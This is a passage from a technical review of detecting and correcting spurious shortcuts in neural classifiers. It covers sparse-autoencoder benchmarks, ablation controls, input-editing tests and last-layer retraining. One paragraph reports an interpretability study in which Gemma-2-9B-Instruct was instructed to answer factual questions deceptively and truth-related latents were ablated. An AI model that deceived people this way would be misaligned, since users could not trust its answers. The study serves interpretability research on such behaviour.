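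Because the gender probe needs gender labels, Spurious Correlation Removal measures how cleanly an SAE lets someone remove a known cue. A high score means that a few latents contain most of the gender information and that ablating them does little harm to the profession information. This would also help someone who didn't know the cue, since they would have only a few latents to recognise, but the test doesn't measure whether they could recognise them.

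The 2024 paper by Karvonen and colleagues also has a version closer to SHIFT. It ranks latents by their effect on the biased profession classifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then identifies the ones unrelated to profession by rating each latent from 0 to 4 for its relation to concepts such as gender and profession. Its ratings agreed moderately with human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It tended to rate related latents as unrelated, which could lead to core features being ablated. Scores before and after this filtering correlated at 0.81, so the faster version, which skips the filtering, is a reasonable substitute for comparing SAEs. Neither version tests whether a reader can identify a cue that nobody has named.

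For the benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven types on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. They used four pairs of professions, with gender as the cue, and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, with the reviewer's sentiment as the cue. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts together in a hierarchy, scored highest on Spurious Correlation Removal at typical levels of sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues report a 30–40% advantage for hierarchical SAEs on this test and one other. The advantage disappeared on Pythia-160M, perhaps because the smaller model represents professions and demographic traits less well.

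More recent results are also mixed. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a training method whose SAEs, with about 65,000 latents, outscored standard ones on Pythia-160M at every level of sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, standard SAEs did slightly better with up to about 110 latents active at once, but beyond that the new ones did better by a growing margin. The choice of SAE can therefore affect how easily a cue can be removed, and the best choice depends on the language model.

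The 2024 results are encouraging for anyone who has to train an SAE for this purpose. Marks and colleagues used SAEs throughout the language model, but Karvonen and colleagues got good results from a single SAE of a newer type. On average, their SAEs reached 85% of their final score after 20 million tokens, the first 10% of training.

### Cues missing from the dictionary or spread across it

A reader can't judge a feature that the SAE has no latent for. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, the error term ε(x) accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Their ranking includes error terms alongside latents, so it can show that something outside the dictionary affects the classifier, but not what it is. Ablating latents leaves it in place. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) presents diagrams of the Bias in Bios classifier for two SAEs, one general and one fine-tuned for a narrower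 domain. Both mark error terms that affect the output.

An SAE is probably more likely to lack a latent for a dataset-specific cue than for gender. General text is full of gendered language, so representing it greatly reduces the SAE's reconstruction error. A phrase from one hospital's report template might be so rare in general text that no latent represents it.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses ΔW, the difference between a weight matrix before and after fine-tuning, instead of using a sparse-autoencoder dictionary. A singular value decomposition splits ΔW into parts, each of which maps one direction in the input activations to one in the output. Under certain assumptions, the largest part reveals the spurious feature without labels for it. The error is smaller when the correlation is more surprising, and the guarantee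 fails when the correlation is a natural one. Even then, a person can inspect the largest parts and decide whether they represent an unwanted cue. The method needs the weights from before fine-tuning, which someone who inherits only the final model may not have.

Even if the dictionary contains the cue, it may be spread over many latents. Larger dictionaries tend to split a broad concept into narrower ones, each with less effect on the output, so some of them may fall below a fixed cut-off for inspection.

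A related problem, feature absorption, arises because SAEs are trained to keep few latents active. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with one latent for pigs and one for mammals would activate both on a text about pigs. If the mammal latent instead responds to all mammals except pigs, the SAE needs one fewer active latent for that text. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words beginning with S that might respond to 95% of such words but miss the rest because other latents have absorbed those cases.

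The same thing could happen with gender in Bias in Bios. Suppose one latent represents feminine pronouns and another represents passages about female nurses. The pronoun latent may not activate on those passages, since the nurse latent already covers them. Someone inspecting the latents would remove the pronoun latent but probably keep the nurse latent, which looks relevant to the profession. The classifier could then still use gender to identify nurses.

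A dictionary whose individual latents are easier to understand can still be worse at isolating a cue. As the number of latents grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, automatic interpretability scores generally improved, but Spurious Correlation Removal scores fell for most types of SAE, with Matryoshka SAEs the main exception. Ablating more latents from the larger dictionaries didn't generally solve the problem. Spurious Correlation Removal scores also fell with size in a separate collection of SAEs for Gemma models, which had 16,000 to a million latents.

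The description of a latent can also be too broad. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that automatic interpretation described as "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC dropped to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French. The latent was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. Ablating such a latent to remove a cue would remove it only in English.

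### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learn different latents. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested how much this matters for ablating latents, using two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs that differed only in their random seed, picked 128 latents from each, and paired each latent with its closest counterpart in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

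For each pair, Li ablated one latent, ablated its counterpart separately, and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output, δ and δ′. The ablation carried over if

Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25,

with both sums taken over the same set of images. If the counterpart changes the output in the same direction but only half as much, the ratio is exactly 0.25 and the pair just passes.

| Setting | Latents per SAE | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Latents that passed with all four other SAEs, of 640 |
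|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 50 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 (58%) |

These rates are far above chance. When Li randomly reassigned the counterparts among the sampled latents, none of 4,608 pairs passed. Even in the best setting, 30% of pairs failed. Counterparts can point in the same direction but respond to different parts of an image, so similar directions don't guarantee similar effects. In the DINOv2 layer 6 setting, 208 of the 512 pairs that matched well on both direction and response weights still failed.

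Few of the failures occur because another SAE splits a latent into several parts. When Li replaced the single counterpart with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other SAE, the number of passes rose only to 345, 1,104 and 1,852.

Dictionary size also seems to matter. Before the main tests, Li tried DINOv2 layer 11 with 6,144 latents, and 41% of the pairs passed, compared with 70% for the same layer with half as many. All of these SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images, and more data might make them more stable. Li also sampled latents without regard to any classifier. The latents behind a strong shortcut could be more stable than average, as the vegetation and open-water concepts were in the repeated NMF runs on Waterbirds.

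Someone who finds a suspicious latent can run a version of this test by training a second SAE with a different seed and checking whether a counterpart has the same effect. Comparing what the two latents add to the layer's activations takes less compute. In Li's three settings, this comparison correctly predicted the full test's outcome for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs. If no counterpart has the same effect, the latent may still matter to the classifier, but its name and boundaries probably depend partly on the particular SAE.

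### The dispute over usefulness

The most extensive evidence against SAEs comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who used them to detect concepts in text. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. For each task they used validation results to choose the best of five ordinary methods, then chose again with a probe on SAE latents added to the options. With plenty of balanced data, they chose the SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding the SAE probe brought no meaningful gain with scarce or unbalanced data either. Compared directly with logistic regression, SAE probes were no better when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

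This last result bears on shortcuts, because a probe that relies on a spurious feature may fail when the texts change. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to improve three such probes, each using eight latents, by having a language model rank the latents by relevance and removing the least relevant. They also told the ranking model how the test texts would differ. Removing latents raised AUC on two of the three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, but the gains were much smaller than the original drop in AUC. They concluded that spurious latents were not the main problem. Some relevant latents, like the one for living rooms, didn't work on the new texts.

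Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a second large evaluation with a similar outcome. Four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected 500 concepts better than an SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than the SAE at making a model write about a given concept. According to Peng and colleagues, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research lower priority in response to these two evaluations.

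Peng and colleagues accept the results but argue that the tests used the wrong kind of task. In each test, the researcher names a concept and the method has to detect it or act on it. Someone who can name the concept can collect examples and train an ordinary classifier on the activations, which contain more information than the SAE's reconstruction of them. An SAE has an advantage when the researcher can't name the concept, because it produces a list of candidates.

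They also argue that errors in a latent do less harm in a search. Once a latent has suggested a concept, such as feminine pronouns, a researcher can label texts for that concept without using the latent. The labels will then include relevant passages where the latent was inactive.

This second argument works for false leads and imprecise latents, since labeling texts can show that a suggested cue is irrelevant. It doesn't work for missing latents, because labeling can't reveal a cue that no latent suggested. The first argument is also weaker as a case for SAEs in particular, because SpRAy, NMF and the PCA search of Neuhaus and colleagues don't require a named concept either. Beating logistic regression doesn't show that SAEs beat those methods.

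An easily interpreted latent does not necessarily reflect something the model learned. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a language model with random weights and on the trained version of the same model. The automatic interpretability scores were only slightly higher for the trained model. The trained model also scored clearly higher on Spurious Correlation Removal, but the random one scored higher on Targeted Probe Perturbation, a related ablation test. Karvonen and colleagues warn that both ablation tests can mislead when used to compare different models.

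### Cues that nobody had named beforehand

Kantamneni and colleagues found an unexpected cue in one of their 113 datasets, where the task is to tell texts by people from texts by ChatGPT. A single latent did this with an AUC of 0.82, but its top examples were mostly full stops and other punctuation. The researchers then found that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Their probes read only the activations at the last token, which probably made this cue especially useful.

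Kantamneni and colleagues then checked whether they could have found the cue without an SAE. They ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it, too, was most active on punctuation. This suggests that the probe had learned the same shortcut and that they could have found it by looking at the probe's top examples. However, they already knew the answer when they ran this check, which makes punctuation easier to recognise as a clue. An ordinary probe also gives only one direction to interpret, and they acknowledge that an SAE can separate several cues of different importance that a single direction would mix together.

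Another of their latents responded to strings of numbers and mathematical notation, yet it identified headlines from the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.78. The correlation appears to be spurious, but they don't explain where it comes from. In a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a latent that responded to ungrammatical text led them to apparent labeling mistakes. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. Logistic regression again found similar mistakes. Someone looking for spurious features by examining a model's errors could use such a latent to separate wrong labels from real counterexamples.

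Researchers have also applied SAEs to the data and models used to train chatbots. Developers often collect human judgements of which of two responses is better and train a reward model to predict them. Peng and colleagues describe a study that used an SAE to find which properties of responses predicted these judgements. People often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject responses that emphasised environmental sustainability. A reward model trained on those judgements could learn the same preferences, but the finding concerns the data and not any particular reward model. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Smith and Brinkmann as showing that SAEs can identify unwanted features in a trained preference model, which is closer to finding a shortcut. Peng and colleagues also propose using SAEs to find illegitimate features in medical prediction models, and they cite several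 cases where medical models relied on such features.

A test with planted correlations gives a better idea of how reliably SAEs reveal unexpected patterns in text. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a corpus of 10,000 texts in which 0.1–1% had an artificial pairing of two properties, such as Croatian text with emoticons. The search looked for pairs of latents that had unrelated meanings but often occurred together. It measured co-occurrence by normalised pointwise mutual information,

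NPMI = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] / (−log p(a, b)),

which is 0 for independent latents and 1 for latents that only ever occur together. If two latents are each active in 1% of texts and both are active in 0.9%, the value is 0.96. With a cut-off of 0.8, the search recovered the planted pairings, and they made up a larger share of the results as the number of planted texts increased. A language model that read the corpus in ten batches usually reported each pairing at least once, but not reliably.

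The same search could be useful on a training set with class labels, where it would list latents that often occur with a class but have no obvious connection to it. In Bias in Bios, it would presumably list a latent for feminine pronouns under "nurse". That would identify a spurious feature without anyone having named gender, but it would not show whether a classifier trained on those biographies uses the feature.

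## Confirming that the model relies on a candidate feature

A latent for feminine pronouns, a cluster of similar attribution maps, or an NMF concept that shows mostly water is only a candidate shortcut until someone shows that the classifier uses it. Someone who acts on a wrong candidate may collect new data for nothing or remove information that the model needs.

Tests that interfere with the cue more directly give stronger evidence that the model relies on it. The weakest test compares the model's predictions on existing examples that contain the cue with its predictions on existing examples that don't. Ablating the feature inside the network gives stronger evidence, and editing inputs so that only the cue changes gives the strongest.

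### Information that the output doesn't use

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count the squares and rectangles in simple images. The network keeps separate activations for each patch of the image, plus a summary from which it produces its answer. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count from the activations for a single object's patch with over 90% accuracy. But when they replaced those activations with ones from an image with a different count, the network's answer didn't change.

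In the middle layers, by contrast, probes predicted the count poorly, yet replacing a patch's activations could change the answer. So a probe's success or failure at detecting water in a bird classifier's activations doesn't prove whether the classifier relies on water.

### A screen on existing examples

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes an automated pipeline that proposes shortcuts that a text classifier might use, then tests whether the classifier relies on them. Its main dataset, MNLI, consists of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither.

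GPT-4o reads batches of pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for "never", "no" or "not" in the hypothesis. The pipeline removes duplicates and faulty code from the 625 proposals, checks that the remaining patterns correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data, and keeps the ten with the highest scores. Nobody has to name a cue, though GPT-4o's training data may have included descriptions of MNLI's well-known biases.

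The screen uses only examples whose true label contradicts the cue. For a cue linked to "contradiction", these are the pairs that are not contradictions. It compares how often the model wrongly predicts "contradiction" with the cue present (p₁) and absent (p₂):

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples and p is the rate in both sets together. Suppose the model predicts "contradiction" for 60 of 200 pairs with the cue and 100 of 1,000 without it. Then p₁ = 0.30, p₂ = 0.10 and p = 160/1,200 = 0.133. The standard error is 0.0263, so z is about 7.6, far above the 2.33 needed for significance at the 1% level in a one-sided test.

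Like the error-based searches, this test needs counterexamples and errors, so it can't work on the Bias in Bios training set. A model that fits its training data perfectly makes no errors on it, so that model has to be tested on held-out data.

Even a very large z is evidence only of a correlation, because examples with the cue may differ in other ways. Suppose the model ignores the cue, but wrongly predicts "contradiction" for 40% of difficult pairs and 5% of easy ones. If five in seven pairs with the cue are difficult, compared with one in seven without it, the error rates are again 30% with the cue and 10% without it. Collecting more data would raise z without ruling out this explanation.

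Ravuru and Srivastava's results show how little the screen can exclude. They fine-tuned two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI. All ten patterns passed the screen for both models, but the later test with edited sentences confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa.

### Ablation and its controls

Ablation changes the network's activations directly, so differences between examples can't explain the result. But removing almost anything from a network can affect its output, so the effect needs to be compared with a baseline. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes amnesic probing, a 2021 method that removes the directions encoding a property and compares the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions.

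This control can overturn a finding. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports ablations on a network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Removing the most active SAE latents affected the network's performance, but removing the same number of random latents had a similar effect, so the ablation gave no evidence that the most active latents had a special role.

Ablating random latents can also be too weak a control, because most latents are inactive on any given input and ablating an inactive latent does nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes a better control, which draws random latents that activate about as often and as strongly as the selected ones, and repeats the draw 20 times.

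Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, added a control for latents that encode a concept without driving the output. They asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge whether factual statements were true or false, and instructed it to answer deceptively. They ranked SAE latents by how closely they aligned with a probe for truth and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Ablating latents that ranked high on both measures changed 13% of answers with 16 latents and 27% with 54. Ablating latents that ranked high only on probe alignment changed about 6%, and ablating random latents changed about 1%. The advantage over the probe-only latents was smaller when they chose latents on half the statements and tested them on the other half. Ablation then changed 12.2% of answers for latents high on both measures, 8.5% for probe-only latents and 1.0% for random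 ones. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, which suggests that the ablations had not simply broken it.

If the experiment passes activations through an SAE, it also needs a reconstruction baseline, because the SAE changes the activations even without ablation. Suppose the correct class scores 12.0 with the original activations, 11.7 after reconstruction, and 11.6 after reconstruction with one latent ablated. The latent's effect is 0.1, not 0.4. Subtracting the latent's contribution from the original activations, as Tiwari and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

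### The aircraft study

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) used both a random latent and a reconstruction baseline. The network classified photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. Its last feature layer divides each image into a 7 × 7 grid, and Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on the activations at those 49 locations.

Sharma chose eight latents that seemed to represent recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each latent, Sharma took the 50 image patches that activated it most. Sharma ablated the latent at the patch's location, then at all 49 locations, and separately blurred the corresponding part of the photograph. The table gives averages over the eight latents. The score is the correct class's logit, the raw output before the network converts it to a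 probability.

| Intervention | Drop in score | Drop with a random latent or region | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the latent at one location | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Ablate the latent everywhere | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% |
| Blur a 3 × 3 block of patches | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% |

Ablating a latent everywhere had about a fifth of the effect of blurring one patch, and about a fiftieth of the effect of blurring the larger block. This is partly because blurring removes more information. Blurring the landing gear also blurs the fuselage around it, which affects every latent that responds to that region. Ablating the latent at just one location had a tiny effect because the network averages its activations over all 49 locations before classifying the image.

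Sharma did not match the random latents to the selected ones by activity, so the comparison is weak. The random latents may have had near-zero effects only because most were inactive. The selected latents still seem to contribute to the score, though none determines the prediction alone.

### Distributed evidence and false negatives

Sharma suggests that the network spreads its evidence over several latents and locations. If a shortcut is spread out in the same way, ablating one latent gives a false negative.

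Suppose a classifier predicts "waterbird" when its score is above zero. For a landbird on water, the bird contributes −1, and three latents for waves, open sea and shoreline contribute +1 each. The total is +2, so the prediction is wrong. Ablating any one of the three lowers the score to +1, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Ablating all three lowers it to −1 and corrects the prediction. Someone who ablated the latents one at a time and counted changed predictions would wrongly conclude that the classifier didn't rely on the background.

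*Many Are My Names* (2026) describes the same problem in language models. Several latents may share one concept, and the model may hold the same information at several tokens, so when an ablation removes it from one token, the model can recover it from another. In a preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed the model's behaviour, even when that behaviour had a known link to the latent.

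It therefore makes sense to ablate related latents together and at every position, as SHIFT does with its 55 latents, and to measure changes in the score as well as the predictions. But ablating more latents doesn't always increase the effect. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the share of changed answers peaked at about 96 latents and then fell, because lower-ranked latents pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

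### When discovery scores fail to predict an intervention

Many searches rank latents by how closely their activity follows a label or an output across natural examples. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such scores generally can't determine the effect of changing a latent. An ablation may create a combination of activations that never occurs in natural examples, so those examples don't show how the output would respond.

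Suppose a latent for reeds and a latent for water always have the same strength, and the output depends only on water. The reeds latent then correlates perfectly with the output, but ablating it doesn't change the output. No amount of natural data could distinguish this network from one that uses only reeds.

Gradients supply the missing information. For an intervention that changes the activations H by Δ(H), the first-order effect on the output F is

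α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)],

the average over examples of the change multiplied by the output's local gradient. A linear probe's prediction can differ from α for three reasons:

- The output may respond unevenly. A "waterbird" score might level off once there is plenty of water, so the slope across all images differs from the average local slope.
- Other latents, or the same latent at other tokens, may vary with the activity that the probe measures, as in the example of reeds and water.
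- The size of the change may vary with the model's sensitivity. Suppose a latent is active in one text out of ten, with a strength of 10, and the gradient is 1 in that text and 0 in the rest. Ablating the latent lowers the output by 1 on average. Multiplying the average change (−1) by the average gradient (0.1) predicts a drop of only 0.1.

Guo and colleagues tested this on four language models, with tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. When ablating a single latent had any effect, gradients predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the probe. The probe did worse than guessing because it read only the final token, and many latents were active only at earlier ones. For those latents it predicted zero, which counted as wrong.

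In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that a discovery method ranked first barely changed that probability, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates that a latent's rank may not match its effect on the output, but doesn't show how often this happens.

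These results favour ranking latents by gradient, as SHIFT does, over ranking them by correlation. But gradient estimates are less accurate for large changes. When Guo and colleagues raised latents to five times their maximum natural strength, the estimate was far off for most of them. Confirming that the model relies on an important candidate therefore requires ablating it.

### Changing only the cue in the input

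An ablation shows that the output depends on some direction in the activations, but a person may have misnamed that direction. Editing the input tests the named cue itself. UNMASK does this in five steps:

1. Take examples that contain the cue and belong to the class linked to it.
2. Ask GPT-4o to rewrite each one with as few changes as possible, so that the cue disappears and the correct label stays the same.
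3. Run the pattern's code to check that the cue has gone, and ask a second language model, Qwen3-32B, to check the label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
4. Compute Δp = p(k | edited text) − p(k | original text), where k is the class linked to the cue.
5. Confirm the cue as a shortcut if the average probability falls by more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives p < 0.01.

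The table shows six of the ten MNLI patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the linked class with and without the pattern, so it measures the correlation in the data.

| Pattern | Linked class | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average Δp for BERT, in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | both |
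| Negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "never" | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

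The strength of the correlation was a poor predictor of reliance. BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same data, but RoBERTa showed no clear dependence on three patterns that BERT used.

The last row leaves open whether the model relies on the pattern, although Ravuru and Srivastava take it as a case where a strong correlation in the data did not become a shortcut. The average drop of 7.4 points is larger than for some confirmed patterns, but the test had only 27 pairs, and they put its statistical power at 0.34. For an effect of this size, the test would have needed roughly 120 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing the 1% threshold.

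Editing errors can also make a model appear to rely on a shortcut that it doesn't use. A human reviewer judged that 94 of 100 accepted edits kept the correct label, including 45 of the 50 from MNLI. Some of the failures softened the meaning, for example by changing "never" to "rarely", which should make even a good model less confident that the sentences contradict each other. If 10% of the edits changed the label and the model completely reversed its answer each time, that alone would lower the average by about 10 points, as much as most of the drops for contradiction patterns.

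Comparing the models partly addresses this worry, because both received the same edited sentences and a real change of meaning should have affected both. For the pattern with "there" and "no", RoBERTa's probabilities hardly changed (p = 0.91), so changed labels probably don't explain BERT's drop. Another useful control would be to rewrite other words while leaving the cue in place, especially for shared words, which are hard to remove without changing much of the sentence.

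UNMASK also removes several cues at once when they appear in the same text, so Δp can overstate the effect of each. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments with toxicity labels, all ten patterns passed this joint test. When each edit removed only one pattern, interjections no longer passed for BERT (p = 0.068).

The method can only test cues that someone can express as code and remove from a text, which excludes most differences of topic or style. With images, a person can paste the same bird onto a different background or paint over a hospital marker, but the change has to be visible and nameable to people. Delzer and Bender note that some alterations to an image change a network's decision without revealing anything about the concepts it relies on.

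### Deciding whether the feature is legitimate

UNMASK's largest effect came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" from CivilComments texts, which lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. This is good evidence that BERT relies on insults, but a moderator could reasonably say that insults are part of what makes a comment toxic. GPT-4o proposed insults even though its instructions were to propose only patterns that the task doesn't logically require.

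It made similar proposals for film reviews, where the patterns included words such as "terrible" and "excellent". This time the test confirmed none of them, and the average changes were below one point. Ravuru and Srivastava explain that such words express the sentiment that the task measures. The edits also had to keep a negative review negative, so GPT-4o presumably replaced "terrible" with another criticism. The result therefore suggests that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words, but it may still depend on other sentiment words. Because an edit that preserves the label can't remove the core feature entirely, the test is less likely to mistake that feature for a shortcut, although it can still do so, as it did with the insults.

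Researchers don't agree on what makes a correlation spurious. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that used a causal definition. The others used one or more of four criteria: whether the correlation holds in new data (126 papers), whether it is relevant to the task (104), whether it causes harm (80), and whether a person would use it (53).

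The criteria can conflict. The outline of the brain is relevant to Alzheimer's disease, but Tinauer and colleagues' networks did worse on scans from other studies when they relied on it. Gender might still predict who is a nurse in new biographies, but a recruiter who used it would treat male nurses unfairly. Even whether a feature is relevant depends on the available labels. ImageNet has a class for the tench, a freshwater fish, but none for anglers, so in a photograph of someone holding a tench, the person counts as background.

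The decision therefore belongs to people who know what the labels mean and how others will use the model. A radiologist can say whether a mark on an X-ray has any bearing on pneumonia, and staff at the hospital that will use the model can say whether their machines leave the same mark. Bell and Wang cite a proposal that developers, intended users and others with different interests should define the conditions for testing a model. People whose comments a toxicity filter might remove also have an interest. UNMASK confirmed that BERT relied on religious and racial terms as well as insults, and a group that includes them could decide that only the identity terms are spurious.

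## Retraining the last layer as a repair and as a diagnostic

Stopping a model from using a confirmed shortcut that people have judged spurious may not require training a new network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that a network that relies on a shortcut often still computes the core features, but its last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. Retraining that layer can repair much of the damage, and the result is also evidence about what the network had learned.

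### Core features in biased networks

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the correlation between bird class and background varied in strength. They tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which for the grey images means accuracy on the worse of the two classes.

| Training birds on the matching background | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
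|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The last network had never seen a counterexample, yet it recognised birds on grey about as well as the network trained on balanced data.

A second experiment used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder object, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. The label depended on the bottom half. When the top half matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new linear classifier, trained on the network's activations for balanced images, still distinguished coats from dresses with high accuracy. But this was no better than the 92.1% that the same procedure achieved with a network trained only on the digits in the top halves. So an accurate linear classifier doesn't prove that the network learned the core feature from its training data. When 1% or 5% of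 the training images were counterexamples, networks trained on the full images did outperform this control.

### Two features and one last layer

Suppose a last layer receives only two activations. The bird activation b averages +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, with normally distributed noise of variance 0.5. The background activation g is exactly +1 on water and −1 on land. The classes are equally common, 95% of birds are on the matching background, and the noise in b has nothing to do with the background. The best last layer for such data computes the log-odds of "waterbird" as

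(2/0.5) b + ln(0.95/0.05) g = 4b + 2.94g.

Ordinary training moves towards these weights because the background is informative in the training data. A waterbird on land has g = −1, so the model classifies it correctly only if b is above 0.74, which happens 64.5% of the time. For a waterbird on water, b only has to be above −0.74, so accuracy is 99.3%. Average accuracy is 97.6%.

If half the birds of each class are on each background, the second weight becomes ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, while the first stays at 4. Accuracy is then 92.1% in every group. Worst-group accuracy rises by 27.6 points with the features unchanged, but average accuracy on the original mix of images falls by 5.5 points.

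Real networks have many more activations, but adding the two contributions is a reasonable simplification for Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

### Deep Feature Reweighting

Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), works as follows:

1. Train a network by ERM on the original data.
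2. Take a held-out set with group labels. Keep every example in the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others.
3. Run these examples through the network and record the activations that enter the last layer. Rescale each activation to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. Discard the old last layer and train a new one by logistic regression. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights (an ℓ1 penalty) sets many of them to zero.
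5. Repeat with ten random balanced samples and average the weights.

On Waterbirds, the balanced set has 532 images, 133 from each of the four groups, while the last layer receives 2,048 activations. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7%.

When DFR appeared in 2022, it roughly matched Group DRO and the other leading methods while using group labels only for the held-out set. It raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

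The retraining images should be new to the network. When Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced set from the training data, CelebA reached 80.7%. They then kept blond men out of the first stage and used them only to retrain the last layer, which raised the result to 89.0%. The network's activations for minority images it has trained on differ from those for new ones, so a last layer fitted to the training images works poorly on new ones. This probably contributed to Delzer and Bender's weak DFR results with training images.

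Building the balanced set requires knowing the spurious cue, unless a search such as SpRAy supplies the group labels. Later methods try to work without group labels.

### Balancing the classes instead of the groups

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) retrained the last layer on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each class, which requires only class labels. They also used smaller, selected sets to adjust the existing last layer instead of training a new one. The table gives worst-group accuracy. In CivilComments, the spurious feature is a mention of gender, religion or another identity, and in MNLI it is negation.

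| Data for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out set, unbalanced | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Held-out set, balanced by class | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Random selection | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Selection by disagreement | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Held-out set, balanced by group (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

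On average, class balancing achieved 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% for the unbalanced set. Waterbirds inflates these averages because balancing the classes in its evenly split validation set also balances the groups. Without Waterbirds, the averages are 91% and 68%.

On CelebA, class balancing helps a lot but leaves the groups very uneven. It raises the share of blond men from 0.9% of the validation images to 3.0%, far below the 25% in DFR. On MNLI, class balancing makes no difference because the classes are already balanced.

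### Selecting examples by disagreement

To get closer to group balance, LaBonte and colleagues developed selective last-layer finetuning (SELF). The most successful version compares the final network f with a copy g saved earlier in training. It selects the n held-out examples with the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence

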